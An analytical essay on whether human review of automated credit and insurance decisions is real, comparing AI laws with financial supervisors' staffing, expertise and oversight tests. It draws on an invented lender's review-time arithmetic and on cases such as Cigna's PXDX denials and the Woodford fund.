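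The lender's figures support the complaint about correlation. Reviewers who never saw the model's recommendation and never made a mistake would still agree with the model in 23,280 of the 24,000 cases, because the model is right in 97% of them. Reviewers who approved every recommendation without reading it would agree in all 24,000. The lender's actual reviewers agree in 23,520. Agreement in any one case is therefore very weak evidence that the model influenced the reviewer's decision.

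In the adopted hiring example, the presumption applies because the manager saw the score, and no longer because the outcome matched it. This answers the objection about correlation but is unlikely to satisfy the Chamber, since the presumption now seems to also cover decisions that went against the tool.

The best reply to the Chamber uses the same arithmetic. If outcomes cannot be used to distinguish an independent reviewer from a rubber stamp, someone has to examine how the reviewer worked, and only the lender can do that. A refused applicant cannot see the reviewer's notes or even know whether there were any. It makes sense to put the burden on the party with the evidence, as the Amsterdam court in effect did with Uber. Losing the argument also has limited consequences for the lender because, as Staney points out, the presumption decides whether the law covers the tool, not whether anyone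 discriminated.

Crenshaw's point about incentives is harder to dismiss. A lender might decide that proving real review costs more than sending the disclosures, and get rid of its reviewers. Applicants would then know that a machine had decided, which is better than pretending a person had. But they would lose whatever protection the reviewers had given them, and a person would look at their case only if they requested a review.

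Other business groups had more practical objections. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, wrote in September that firms could have as little as two months between the final rules and the law taking effect. It considered this too short to set up reviews by qualified, trained people who can see the primary evidence. The complaint is reasonable, but it also suggests that some lenders do not have such reviewers now. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, complained that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's, where the technology must replace or substantially replace human decision-making. By contrast, EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined two consumer groups in October to ask Colorado for stronger rules.

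### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act differs from all of these because human oversight does not exempt an organisation from any of its requirements. Oversight is itself compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include most models that assess people's creditworthiness.

Article 14 requires the company that builds the system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its capabilities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor how the system performs, and suspend its use if there is reason to think that the system presents a serious enough risk.

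This split could leave a gap. A vendor can supply a good override button and a clear warning about automation bias, and the lender can assign trained people with full authority to override the system, but the reviewers may still approve everything. Both companies would have a good case that they had complied, because the two articles mostly describe what people must be able to do.

The Act treats banks and other regulated financial institutions as meeting their duty to monitor the system if they follow the internal governance rules in financial services law. A financial supervisor may therefore judge part of a bank's control over AI using rules that were not written for AI.

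These duties were originally due to apply to credit models from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

### The laws beside the financial indicators

The table compares the main requirements for human involvement with the indicators that financial supervisors use. The GDPR column includes the European guidelines, and the Colorado column covers the evidence that rebuts the presumption.

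| Indicator | GDPR | UK (ICO draft) | California | Colorado | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing and time | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Reasonable time for the review | "Necessary support" |
| Expertise | Competence to change the decision | Training on the system | Knows how to interpret the output | Subject-matter expertise | Competence and training |
| Authority | To change the decision | To change the decision | To make or change the decision | To conduct own review | To oversee the system |
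| Records | Degree of involvement, in the impact assessment | How the person was involved | Not part of the definition | Evidence of the review | System logs |
| Overrides | Actual influence on the result | Ability to influence the outcome | Not counted | A contrary decision helps | Must be possible |
| Power to stop the system | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Required |
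| Mainly concerns | Capacity and exercise | Capacity and exercise | Capacity and exercise | Capacity and exercise | Capacity |

Like fund supervisors, all five tests require authority and some kind of knowledge. They are much weaker on staffing. EU fund managers will have to report how many full-time equivalents monitor their delegates, but only Colorado's test mentions the reviewer's time, and it sets no minimum. Only the AI Act includes the power to stop the system, probably because the other tests are about individual decisions. For example, a reviewer can reverse one loan refusal without being able to stop the lender from using the model.

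None of the five tests requires proof that human oversight improves decisions or reduces risks. Some of the wording comes close, such as the ICO's requirement that review has an "actual impact on the outcome", but a reviewer who replaces a good decision with a bad one also has an impact. The AI Act states that oversight should aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but does not require anyone to measure whether it does.

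This is understandable, because rights under these laws belong to individuals, and nobody can tell from a single case whether reviewers improve decisions in general. Some people would also say that an applicant deserves to have a person consider their case even if the person is no more accurate than the machine. But an organisation that relies on human review as a safeguard against errors is claiming that the review reduces them, and it could pass every one of these tests even if that claim were false. Suppose that 100 of the lender's 480 overrides corrected mistakes and the other 380 introduced them. The lender would make 1,000 wrong decisions that month, compared with 720 if it had used the model alone. Its reviewers could still have had all the time, expertise and authority on Colorado's list, and kept detailed notes showing that they did.

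## Staffing and time: are there enough people to do the work?

The EU's original fund directive required at least two people to run a fund management company, but set no number for the staff who oversee the firms it delegates work to. National supervisors had to judge how many were enough. When British firms began applying for EU licences after the Brexit vote, supervisors started using numerical standards because they wanted a firmer basis than judgement.

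### The number three

In its July 2017 opinion, ESMA told supervisors to apply "additional scrutiny" to any relocating firm with fewer than three locally based full-time equivalents choosing investments, managing risk or monitoring delegates. An office manager therefore did not count, and a director who worked half of each week for the firm counted as half. The threshold applied even to small firms with simple strategies.

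ESMA thought it unlikely that one person would have the knowledge, experience and time to monitor several complex functions, but it did not work out how long the monitoring takes. Its figure of three was only the point below which supervisors should ask more questions. ESMA also listed fifteen factors, such as the number of funds and how often they trade, that might mean a firm needed more people.

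Luxembourg turned this trigger into a minimum in 2018, when its supervisor, the CSSF, issued Circular 18/698. According to Lexgo's *New CSSF circular on AIFMs UCITS mancos*, every investment management company must employ at least three full-time equivalents who live in Luxembourg or the surrounding region, and stricter rules apply to firms that manage more than €1.5 billion. Dechert's *Luxembourg CSSF reshapes organisational rules of UCITS* notes that the CSSF also went further than ESMA by limiting how many roles one person may hold.

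Those limits address a problem that head counts miss. A professional director can sit on the boards of many firms, and each firm can truthfully list that director among its people. Mondaq's *CSSF issues new substance circular for Luxembourg investment fund managers* explains that under the circular, a director may in principle hold up to 20 mandates (appointments of this kind) and work up to 1,920 hours a year in total, with some flexibility for mandates within the same family of funds. Someone at both limits has an average of 96 hours a year for each mandate, or one eight-hour day a month. A Luxembourg consultant told Funds Europe that the limits would not cause the industry any problems, which could mean that they were sensible or that hardly anyone was near them.

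AIFMD II sets a lower minimum for the whole EU. At least two people must run the manager full-time, and they must live in the EU, though not necessarily in the manager's own country. The European Union added that larger or more complex managers might need more people. The Dutch regulator's *AIFMD II update 1* (AFM, 2025) takes "full-time" to mean 36 hours a week, whereas Luxembourg's annual limit is based on a 40-hour week. The new minimum changes little in countries that already had their own. A&L Goodbody's *AIFMD 2 changes relating to delegation authorisation reporting and conflicts of interest* calls this welcome news for Irish managers, and Ogier's *Understanding AIFMD II* (2024) considers Luxembourg's practice already in line with the new minimum.

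### What Ireland found when it checked

Ireland's rules for fund managers are known as CP86, after the consultation that produced them. The central bank published its guidance in December 2016, and existing firms had until July 2018 to comply. The bank then reviewed all 358 active fund management companies. The review lasted 18 months and involved more than 30 of the bank's staff, who sent out an 88-item questionnaire, read about 1,480 documents and held 30 on-site meetings.

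The Central Bank of Ireland's *Thematic review of fund management companies' governance, management and effectiveness* (2020) found that many firms licensed before the guidance did not have enough staff. The people in charge of managerial functions often gave too little time to the role, and the bank found weaknesses in how they reviewed delegates' monthly reports. Firms with fewer staff often relied too heavily on their parent group or their delegates. The bank said it expected firms to have at least three full-time equivalent staff, and that this was enough only for the smallest and simplest firms.

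Each firm also had a director whose duties included monitoring whether it had enough staff. Many of these directors told the bank they were satisfied with staffing levels but could not show how they had reached that conclusion. An auditor of AI review should expect the same from a manager who believes the workload is fine but has never timed the reviewers.

The Central Bank of Ireland surveyed the industry again in June 2022. Its *Follow up on thematic review of fund management companies’ governance* (2022) reports that the average firm had 10 full-time equivalents in managerial and supporting roles, up from 3.2 in 2019. Much of this increase reflects a fall in the number of firms from 358 to 148. Most of the firms that disappeared were self-managed funds, and many had moved their business to larger management companies. Multiplying the averages by the number of firms gives a rise in total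 staffing from roughly 1,150 to 1,480 full-time equivalents, or about 29%, in an industry whose assets had also grown considerably.

Some of the improvement was real, since the ten largest firms had roughly tripled their staff in managerial functions. The rule may also have worked by driving out firms that could not afford to comply (the bank thought cost might have played a part). But the bank said it had not reviewed whether firms had fully implemented its guidance, so the survey measures how many supervisors there were, not how well they supervised.

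### Secondees, part-timers and "support"

In 2020, the Irish bank also wrote that its framework gave newly licensed firms appropriate staffing. A committee of experts from ESMA and national supervisors (NCAs) later looked at some of those firms and disagreed. ESMA's *Peer review into the NCAs’ handling of relocation to the EU* (2022) covers June 2017 to December 2020. For fund managers, the committee examined France, Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, using questionnaires, virtual visits and a small sample of licensing files. The committee warned that the files alone could not support general conclusions.

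All four countries had a minimum of three, but they counted differently:

| Country | Minimum for the smallest firms | ESMA's rating for checks on staff and technical resources |
|---|---|---|
| France | Three full-time equivalents, including one full-time senior manager | Fully met expectations |
| Luxembourg | Three full-time equivalents and two senior managers | Partially met expectations |
| Ireland | Three people, not necessarily full-time | Did not meet expectations |
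| Netherlands | Three people, not necessarily full-time | Did not meet expectations |

In one Irish case, headcount greatly overstated the time available for the work. The central bank licensed a firm that would manage more than €80 billion in its first year with two employees, one of whom was a personal assistant and office manager. Five part-time secondees from another Irish company filled the senior management roles, and three support staff worked in the United Kingdom. An organisation chart would have shown ten people, but each secondee had seven to nine other mandates. If they had divided their time equally among their mandates, the five would have supplied little more than half of one full-time person. The secondees also worked from a different office and did not have full access to the firm's systems.

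Luxembourg's supervisor measured staffing in full-time equivalents and still approved a thinly staffed firm. The firm, a property fund manager with €5 billion under management, had applied to take on another €65 billion. Its four senior managers amounted to 2.15 full-time equivalents, and one of them lived in the United Kingdom and spent a fifth of their time on the firm. The firm promised to grow from 11 employees to 25, seven of whom it would share with another company in its group. The supervisor told the committee that the new funds arrived only after the hiring, but it had not made the hiring a condition of the licence.

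A Dutch fund management firm with €33 billion had 35 staff, so it would have passed any head count. But it delegated all of its portfolio management and much of its daily risk management to a British company in the same group. The committee thought too few of the firm's added staff were there to do the fund work. The British company also provided services under an agreement that the Dutch regulator did not treat as delegation. ESMA found similar arrangements in most of the cases it sampled, under names such as "support", "insourcing" and "assistance". ESMA responded that EU law exempts only a narrow set of supporting tasks, such as cleaning, catering and payroll.

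As a cross-check, the committee looked at who was paid for the work. In the Irish cases, the local firms passed up to 90% of their management fees to the British group for managing the portfolios. This check is useful because a firm can add a name to an organisation chart more easily than it can disguise whom it pays.

Supervisors also disagreed about which firms were small enough for lighter treatment, such as letting one person combine roles that might conflict. One criterion was the value of the assets a firm managed, but the threshold was €500 million in one country and €10 billion in another.

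Ireland's central bank says the findings misrepresent its standards and that staffing in the two cases had improved before the review, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank rejects negative European watchdog findings on Brexit-related approvals* (2022). Luxembourg's supervisor also rejected the criticism, according to Investment Officer's *Luxembourg fund managers ordered to review costs and fees*. Their objection to the sample size is reasonable. The later staffing improvements are a weaker defence, because ESMA's 2017 opinion had asked supervisors to make sure firms would comply from their first day.

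### Trading desks without the risk

The same problem arose in a different form at banks that moved business from London. In spring 2020 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, began to review 264 trading desks at seven institutions. About 70% of the desks used "back-to-back" booking, in which the bank's EU company makes a trade with a client and then passes the risk on, usually to another company in its group. Around 20% were "split desks", where the main desk is abroad and a copy of it manages only the risk that arises in the euro area.

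The ECB concluded that the banks did not yet fully control their own balance sheets. Bloomberg's *ECB Says 21% of Trading Desks in Brexit Bank Review Face Action* (2022) reports that 21% of the desks warranted targeted action. IFR's *ECB targets 56 trading desks in “empty shells” clampdown* reports that the ECB could demand more traders for these 56 desks, more senior traders, or a local head of desk whose pay depends on the desk's performance. Arab News' *ECB to force UK-based investment banks to relocate staff, trading* adds that the ECB could also require banks to rely less on passing risk around the group.

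The ECB started with the risk, traced where it went, and then considered whether the people there could handle it. Counting traders would have been of little use, since a desk can have plenty of staff and no risk for them to manage. A similar approach works for AI review, starting with the cases and measuring how much of anyone's time each one gets.

### Minutes per case

A fund manager does not sign off every trade, so it may be reasonable for ten people to supervise billions of euros. The invented lender makes a stronger claim, which is that a person checks every application. Its workload therefore rises with the number of cases, and an auditor can calculate the average time available for each:

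reviewers × minutes available per reviewer ÷ cases = minutes per case

The lender has six reviewers for 24,000 cases a month, and each reviewer has 140 hours (8,400 minutes) a month. That gives 6 × 8,400 ÷ 24,000 = 2.1 minutes per case.

Suppose it takes 8 minutes to read an application file properly. Reading every file would take 192,000 minutes a month, which is the work of about 23 reviewers, and the lender has roughly a quarter that many.

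The reviewers' total time limits how many files they can read in full, even if they skim the easy cases and study the hard ones. The lender might say they work this way, which would be sensible and would not show up in an average. The six reviewers have 50,400 minutes between them, enough to read 6,300 files in full if they spend no time on the other 17,700. If they spend 30 seconds on each file they don't read in full, they can read only 5,120. At least 73% of applicants therefore did not get a full reading, however the reviewers divided their time.

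This also limits how many mistakes the reviewers can catch. If mistakes only show up on a full reading, and the reviewers pick 6,300 files at random, they will come across about 189 of the month's 720 wrong recommendations. They could find more if they chose files that were more likely to contain mistakes, or if some mistakes were obvious at a glance, but the lender would need evidence for either.

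The 8-minute figure is the most open to dispute, since a lender that wants to pass will say that 2 minutes is plenty. To set the figure, the auditor should time a few experienced loan officers as they decide a random set of files without the model's recommendation. The reviewers' current pace is a poor guide, because people with a quota have already learned to work at the speed it requires. Different kinds of case need separate figures, because a reviewer can refuse an applicant under the legal age in seconds but might need half an hour for a self-employed applicant with three years of uneven accounts. These measurements would also help define phrases like Colorado's "time reasonably necessary".

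The 140 hours need checking too. They should exclude training, meetings and any other job the reviewer does, for the same reason that ESMA counted full-time equivalents instead of names. They should also allow time for handling disagreements with the model. If investigating and writing up an override takes 15 minutes, the lender's 480 overrides take 7,200 minutes, leaving about 1.8 minutes for each remaining case instead of 2.1. Because overrides take this extra time, a reviewer who is behind schedule has a reason to agree with the model.

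Monthly totals can also hide a rush. If half the applications arrive in the last week of the month, reviewers have about one minute for each. The Irish central bank told fund managers to plan for the extra staff they would need in a crisis. For a lender, such a crisis might be a week when the model starts to go wrong and every file needs a closer look.

### When a sample is enough

If the lender doesn't want to pay for 17 more reviewers, it could stop claiming that a person reviews every case and give its six reviewers fewer files, so that they can read each one properly.

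Reviewing a random sample of 1,000 files at 8 minutes each takes 8,000 minutes, slightly less than one reviewer's month. The sample should contain about 30 wrong recommendations. If the reviewers recognise them, the lender could estimate that the model's error rate is probably between 2% and 4%, which is precise enough to notice if the rate doubles. The other five reviewers could read another 5,250 files, chosen because mistakes in them would do the most harm or are most likely.

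The random part matters because reviewers who read only the cases that look doubtful will miss mistakes the model makes with high confidence. Someone also has to act on the results. If the sample shows that the model wrongly refuses people who have recently changed jobs, the lender should correct the model and go back to the applicants it has already refused.

But a sample does little for most of the people in this month's cases. About 690 of the 720 mistakes would be in files outside the random 1,000. Sampling therefore makes the most sense when the organisation can easily undo a mistake later and the person affected can easily ask for a review. It is a poor substitute when the harm is immediate or permanent, as with a decision to stop someone's medical treatment. Under most laws on automated decisions, the unread cases would also count as automated.

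Where those conditions hold, openly reviewing only a sample of files seems better than spending 2.1 minutes on every one. It takes the same staff time, lets the lender measure how well its model works, and does not leave 24,000 applicants believing that somebody has read their file.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known figures on review time come from Cigna, a large American health insurer. In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on internal documents about a Cigna system called PXDX. The software checked each claim against the tests and treatments Cigna would pay for with that diagnosis, and Cigna's doctors then signed off the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

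At that rate, the doctors spent about 100 hours in total on 300,000 claims. In that time, they could have given careful five-minute reviews to only 1,200 claims, or 0.4%. The invented lender's reviewers have about a hundred times as long for each case as the doctors spent.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PXDX was simple sorting technology that matched codes, did not use AI, and was meant to speed up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures. The review took place after patients had been treated, so in Cigna's view it did not deny anyone care.

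None of this suggests that the doctors read the patients' files. Cigna's defence is, in effect, that they did not need to because matching codes was enough. That may be true of some claims, but for those it is hard to see what the doctor's signature added. If a refusal did depend on medical judgement, 1.2 seconds was too short to exercise it.

Patients brought a class action against Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed parts of the case but allowed others to go ahead. One issue was that the patients' insurance plans said a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. The judge found it plausible that leaving this decision to software broke those terms. The ruling addressed whether the patients' allegations could support a claim, not whether they were true.

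Cigna's figures are low enough on their own to show that the doctors did not review most of the claims individually, but a high figure would not prove that a review was careful. If the lender hires the 17 extra reviewers, its reviewers will have just over 8 minutes for each case. They might read every file with care, or they might agree with the model's recommendation within 20 seconds and spend the rest of the time on something else. Logs of how long each file stayed open would not show which they did, because a file can be open while nobody reads it, and reviewers who know that their manager checks the logs will learn to leave it open. Even a reviewer who reads for the full 8 minutes may spend them looking for reasons to agree with the model, or may not know enough about lending to see what is wrong.

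An auditor should still do this calculation first. The lender already has the number of reviewers, their hours and the number of cases, so the auditor only needs to add a fair estimate of the reading time. If the time available per case is far below that estimate, training certificates and well-written procedures cannot make the claim that a person reviews every case credible.

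## Expertise, authority and independence of the people in charge

With 17 more reviewers, the invented lender would have time to read every file. A head count doesn't show whether those reviewers know enough about lending to see when a recommendation is wrong, have the authority to change it, and can do so without being penalized. They would need all three. A reviewer who loses a bonus for disagreeing with the model, for example, has a reason to keep quiet.

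### Effective challenge

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued guidance on the harm that a wrong or misused model can do to a bank. The Federal Reserve published it as SR 11-7. The agencies called for "effective challenge", which means that capable and objective people criticise a bank's models and get them changed when necessary. According to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the 2011 guidance made effective challenge depend on "incentives, competence, and influence".

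The people who challenge a bank's models need competence, influence and independence. Competent critics without influence can find problems, but nobody acts on what they report. A committee with influence but no competence can block any model, but doesn't know which ones to block. A skilled, senior critic whose bonus depends on launching the model on time has a reason to find nothing wrong with it.

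On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new joint guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge but describes the people who carry it out differently. They need appropriate expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and the standing and influence to bring about change. Incentives are now covered in a separate passage on conflicts of interest, which gives the example of staff who build models and staff who check them.

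The old word, "incentives", is more useful for an audit of AI because it directs the auditor to the pay scheme. A bank can make its critics look independent by putting them in a separate department, yet still pay everyone more when models go into use quickly. The new guidance does warn that the quality of a check depends on its rigour, not on the checkers' place in the organisation chart.

The new guidance is also weaker in practice. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that failing to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional statistical models, such as traditional credit-scoring models, and simpler kinds of AI. It excludes generative and agentic AI, such as a language model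 that reads loan applications, as too new and fast-changing. The agencies said they would soon ask for information about how banks use AI, including these newer systems.

An organization that buys a model from a vendor still needs to challenge it. The Federal Reserve accepts that a vendor may keep its code and data secret, but expects the bank to understand the model's design and performance and to monitor its results. At the lender, this is a job for the managers who chose the model. The six reviewers challenge individual recommendations, which takes different knowledge, but they need influence and the right incentives just as much as the managers do.

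### The Woodford fund

Neil Woodford was a popular British fund manager whose firm, Woodford Investment Management (WIM), launched the Woodford Equity Income Fund in 2014. WIM picked the investments as the delegate of Link Fund Solutions, the authorised manager, which was legally responsible for the fund. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Link describes in detail what went wrong.

The fund grew to almost £10.2 billion by May 2017 and had generally beaten the British stock market until then. Investors could expect their money back within four days of asking, but many of the fund's holdings were *illiquid*, meaning they would take much longer to sell at a reasonable price. This became a serious problem from mid-2017, when performance fell and investors began to leave.

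WIM tended to pay departing investors by selling whatever was easiest to sell. Suppose a £100 million fund has half its money in easily sold shares. If investors withdraw £30 million and the manager sells only those shares, they fall from 50% of the fund to 29%. Investors who leave early get their money, but each withdrawal leaves the rest with a larger share of theirs in assets that are hard to sell. The usual protection is "vertical slicing", which means selling the same proportion of every holding.

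Link was aware of the fund's liquidity problem. In November 2017, it wrote in an internal note that Woodford was "in need of better management of its liquidity", and the next day it described the fund in an analysis as having reached a "tipping point". In December, someone at Link wrote of "the perilous state of the liquidity". The FCA found no evidence that Link conveyed the urgency of this warning to WIM.

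Link also had the power to require vertical slicing, ban new investments in assets that were hard to sell, or suspend withdrawals. Instead, in May 2018 it limited holdings that would take over 180 days to sell to 35% of the fund, and those that would take over 30 days to 70%. One person at Link thought these figures simply reflected the state of the fund at the time and were there to stop it getting worse. WIM did not believe it had agreed to hard limits. Over time, both firms came to treat the limits as an acceptable way to run the fund.

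In September 2018, WIM pressed Link to change how it measured liquidity. At the end of that month, 37.41% of the fund was in the slowest-to-sell category, which breached the 35% limit. Under the new method, the figure for the same holdings was 24.6%, because Link now counted a year of trading on all exchanges, which made the holdings look quicker to sell. There was a case for counting more exchanges, but Link left its limits unchanged and stopped relying on two other measures that would have continued to show breaches.

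Both the old method and the new one assumed that the fund could sell 100% of the market's normal daily trading volume in a day without moving the price. In October 2018, an independent expert told Link that the usual assumption was 20–30% and recommended that it review the figure, but Link did not change it. Link already used 25% in some of its other measures. The FCA calculated that if Link had also used 25% here, and changed how it sorted the holdings to match, the fund would have been in continuous breach of Link's own warning levels from July 2018.

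WIM also found a way around the rule that no more than 10% of the fund could be in unlisted companies. Four of these companies listed their shares on a small exchange in Guernsey, so they no longer counted towards the 10%. Only one trade in any of them was recorded before the fund closed, and it was between two Woodford funds. Staff at Link understood that a listing of this kind did not improve liquidity (one called the first proposal "at best a sideshow"), but Link let WIM use the method again.

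In September 2018, Link told WIM that the fund needed to become considerably more liquid, and WIM replied that it saw no such need. In December, Link asked WIM to cut the hard-to-value assets from 19% of the fund to less than 10%, but set no deadline. WIM promised a fuller response but never sent one. A week later, someone at Link noted that WIM was "still too relaxed about things". When Link demanded "concrete actions" in March 2019, WIM pointed out that the plan Link had approved only required it to prepare for a breach at that stage.

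Link relied on WIM to tell it what the investors were planning. On 31 May 2019, Kent County Council told WIM that it was withdrawing its whole £237 million, and Link received the instruction on the morning of 3 June. Link suspended the fund that day, and it never reopened. At the time of the suspension, the fund was worth just over £3.5 billion, and only 8% of its holdings could be sold within a week.

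### What the FCA found about each firm

The FCA found that from 31 July 2018 Link had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, and treated the investors who stayed unfairly. It calculated that they would have received about £298 million more if everyone had shared equally in the proceeds of sales from November 2018 onwards. Link could not afford that much and agreed, without admitting liability, to a scheme worth up to £230 million, including about £60 million from its parent company. Of the investors who voted, 93.7% were in favour, and the High Court approved the scheme in February 2024. Payments were starting when the FCA published its findings that April.

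The regulator decided against proposing a £50 million fine so that more money would be left for investors. It had done much the same in 2012 and 2017, when it publicly censured Link, under an earlier name, for poor oversight of other funds. The 2012 case also involved a failure to monitor liquidity. The 2017 censure came ten days before the internal note about Woodford's liquidity.

In August 2025, the FCA announced that it had decided to fine WIM £40 million and Neil Woodford almost £5.9 million, and to ban him from senior manager roles and from managing funds for retail investors. It concluded that they had made unreasonable investment decisions, and that Woodford did not accept any responsibility for overseeing the fund's liquidity. It also thought he had failed to oversee his firm's dealings with Link after Link raised concerns. Compliance Monitor's *Neil Woodford cases, which centre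 on Compliance team relationships, go to Tribunal* reports that a significant part of the case was his relationship with the risk and compliance staff at WIM, a firm that carried his name.

These findings about Woodford and WIM are provisional. Both have taken their cases to the Upper Tribunal, which will consider the matter afresh (Irwin Mitchell, *Woodford Investment Management*, 2025). WIM said it "strongly disagree[d]" with the regulator (Thomas, *FCA launches legal action against former fund manager Neil Woodford*). The cases were still pending in late August 2026 (Mishcon de Reya, *Sharing views or providing regulated investment advice?*, 2026).

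### An overseer hired by its delegate

WIM designed the fund and then hired Link as its authorised manager. Link therefore had a commercial reason not to upset the firm it oversaw, as do other managers that host a fund for their delegate.

The findings do not establish that Link was lenient with WIM to protect its fees. The FCA treated Link's breaches as negligent or inadvertent. Link managed about 175 funds, so it may not have depended much on this one, but many of its other clients might have been watching how it treated Woodford.

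Some of the failure had little to do with money, since an overseer with no commercial ties to WIM could still have made the mistake about trading volumes. Lack of skill less easily explains why Link's staff repeatedly recognised the danger and then accepted WIM's refusals. They may have feared losing a client, deferred to a famous investor, or been in the habit of avoiding arguments.

An auditor rarely gets proof of motive and does not really need it. Checking whether the overseer treats one delegate differently from the rest is more practical. From January 2018, Link measured the Woodford fund's liquidity with a model it used for no other fund. Link called this a "bespoke control mechanism", and a fund in trouble may well need one. But an auditor who saw that a later change to the model, made at the delegate's request, had removed a breach would have had good reason to investigate.

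### Can the reviewers explain what might be wrong?

To test expertise at the lender, an auditor could pick a few recent files at random and ask the reviewer who signed them which facts the recommendation mostly depends on, which of those could be wrong or out of date, and what further information would change the decision.

Suppose the model recommends a loan to a self-employed builder whose average income looks healthy. A good reviewer might notice that most of the income came from one large contract and ask whether that contract has ended. A weak reviewer would say only that the score was above the cut-off. Both might meet California's requirement to know how to interpret the output. The auditor will need an experienced loan officer to judge the reviewers' answers, and should include files where the recommendation was sound, because some reviewers can find fault with any recommendation.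 Even a good interview does not prove that the reviewer would have noticed the problem unprompted, which planted errors can test.

The lender's managers need a different kind of expertise, and the Woodford case suggests where to look. Suppose the lender must call in the vendor if more than 2.5% of recommendations are wrong, and the current rate is 3%, or 720 mistakes. The vendor then suggests counting only bad loans as mistakes, because wrongly refusing someone does not lead to a default. If 300 of the 720 mistakes are wrongful refusals, the rate drops to 1.75% and the lender is back within its limit, although the model has not changed. The auditor should ask who proposed each change to the error measure, and calculate the old measure alongside the new one.

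### What happens to people who disagree?

Besides checking that the job description gives reviewers the power to override, the auditor should ask whether an override needs a team leader's consent and how often the team leader refuses. If the lender checks overrides closely but never checks agreements, reviewers will learn that agreeing is less trouble. The auditor could also ask managers to show the last change they demanded from the vendor, the deadline they set, and what they did when it passed. Link's request of December 2018 would have failed this test on the deadline.

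Penalties for disagreeing may not be obvious. The lender divides 24,000 cases a month among six reviewers, so each has a target of 4,000. The average reviewer makes 80 overrides, each of which takes 15 minutes. A colleague who works at the same pace but makes 160 overrides will finish only about 3,430 cases, 14% below the target, and will look slow on a manager's spreadsheet.

This can happen without anyone at the lender intending it, so the auditor should compare the reviewers' appraisals, bonuses and contract renewals with how often they disagree with the model. With only six reviewers, the comparison will be weak evidence, so it is also worth reading the appraisals and talking to reviewers who have left. The easiest fix is to exclude time spent on overrides from the target. Paying a bonus for each override would be a mistake, because it would reward reviewers for rejecting good recommendations.

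The auditor should also find out who sets the target. A manager who promised the board that the model would save money has a reason to keep it high. The lender would do better to base the target on measured reading times and let someone whose pay does not depend on volume set it.

The lender starts from a better position than Link in one respect, because it pays the vendor and not the other way round. It loses that advantage if the vendor also supplies, trains or assesses the reviewers. The vendor probably knows the model's weaknesses better than anyone, which is a good reason to involve it in training, but letting it assess reviewers is more dangerous. If the vendor marks reviewers by how often they agree with the model, it will record justified overrides as mistakes, and reviewers who want to keep their jobs will stop overriding the model. Even under a fairer standard, the vendor has an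 interest in the result, because every confirmed error in the model is bad for its business. The lender should set the standard itself and have a third party apply it.

### When the system is better than its reviewers

A serious objection to asking for expertise at all is that, if the model makes better decisions than the reviewers, a confident expert may do more harm than a person who simply signs off on the model's decisions.

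For example, suppose the lender's reviewers, working alone, would decide correctly in 90% of cases, compared with the model's 97%, and that their mistakes are independent of the model's. If they override the model every time they disagree, they will correct 648 of its 720 mistakes but replace 2,328 correct recommendations with wrong ones. The lender would end up with 2,400 mistakes instead of 720, even though its reviewers know a good deal about lending.

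It makes no sense to require reviewers to be better than the model at its own task, and overseers have seldom had to meet that standard. Link needed to work out whether Neil Woodford's fund could repay people within four days. Somebody with no talent for investing could have done that with reasonable figures for trading volumes, and the fund's good years up to 2017 were no evidence either way. Link did not need to be better than Woodford at picking shares, and the FCA did not criticise it for failing to be.

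A less accurate reviewer can also have information that the model lacks. An applicant's missed payments may belong to somebody else with the same name, or a letter may show that the applicant starts a new job on Monday. Suppose 500 of the month's files are missing a relevant fact, and the model is wrong in 150 of them. If the reviewers find those facts, decide only those 500 cases themselves, and are right 90% of the time, they will make 50 mistakes instead of 150. The lender's total mistakes fall from 720 to 620, even though the reviewers are no more accurate than before.

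This only works if the reviewers leave the other 23,500 cases alone, which is difficult for people who trust their own judgement. They need to recognise whether they have information the model lacked or merely interpret the same information differently. Recognising this is a kind of expertise too, and an auditor can test for it by asking a reviewer what the extra information was. The reviewers also need enough time to investigate, and 2.1 minutes is too short to telephone an employer.

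The lender could eventually add many of these facts to the file, and the model might then use them better than a person would. A system that reads letters and asks applicants its own questions would leave reviewers with less to contribute. It would then be reasonable to have fewer reviewers and to stop claiming that their approval makes each case safer.

Managers would still have a job, because they can find out how well a model works without outperforming it. The Federal Reserve recommends comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. For a lending model, a manager can do this by counting how many borrowers defaulted, even if the manager could never have predicted which ones would.

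The lender usually has no repayment data for refused applicants, because they never got a loan. It could make small loans to a random few of the people the model would refuse and see how many repay them. It would lose some money, but it would learn something about the model's wrongful refusals that it could not learn from its reviewers' second opinions.

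## Decision records and what they can prove

An auditor can interview the lender's reviewers about last week's files, but many of the decisions worth checking are months old, and the reviewers have forgotten them or left. For those decisions, the auditor depends on records. Financial supervisors also depend on records when they ask who made a decision last spring, a board in Dublin or its delegate in New York.

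Supervisors can read the delegate's reports, the minutes of the meeting where the board discussed them, the questions directors asked, and records of what happened next. The most useful records tend to show a decision changing. Suppose New York proposes putting up to 20% of a fund into unlisted companies. A director in Dublin emails to ask how long the shares would take to sell, the board postpones the item for a month, and the policy it finally adopts sets a limit of 10%. The minutes may record only that the board approved the policy, but the email, the delay and the lower limit are good evidence that somebody in Dublin influenced the decision.

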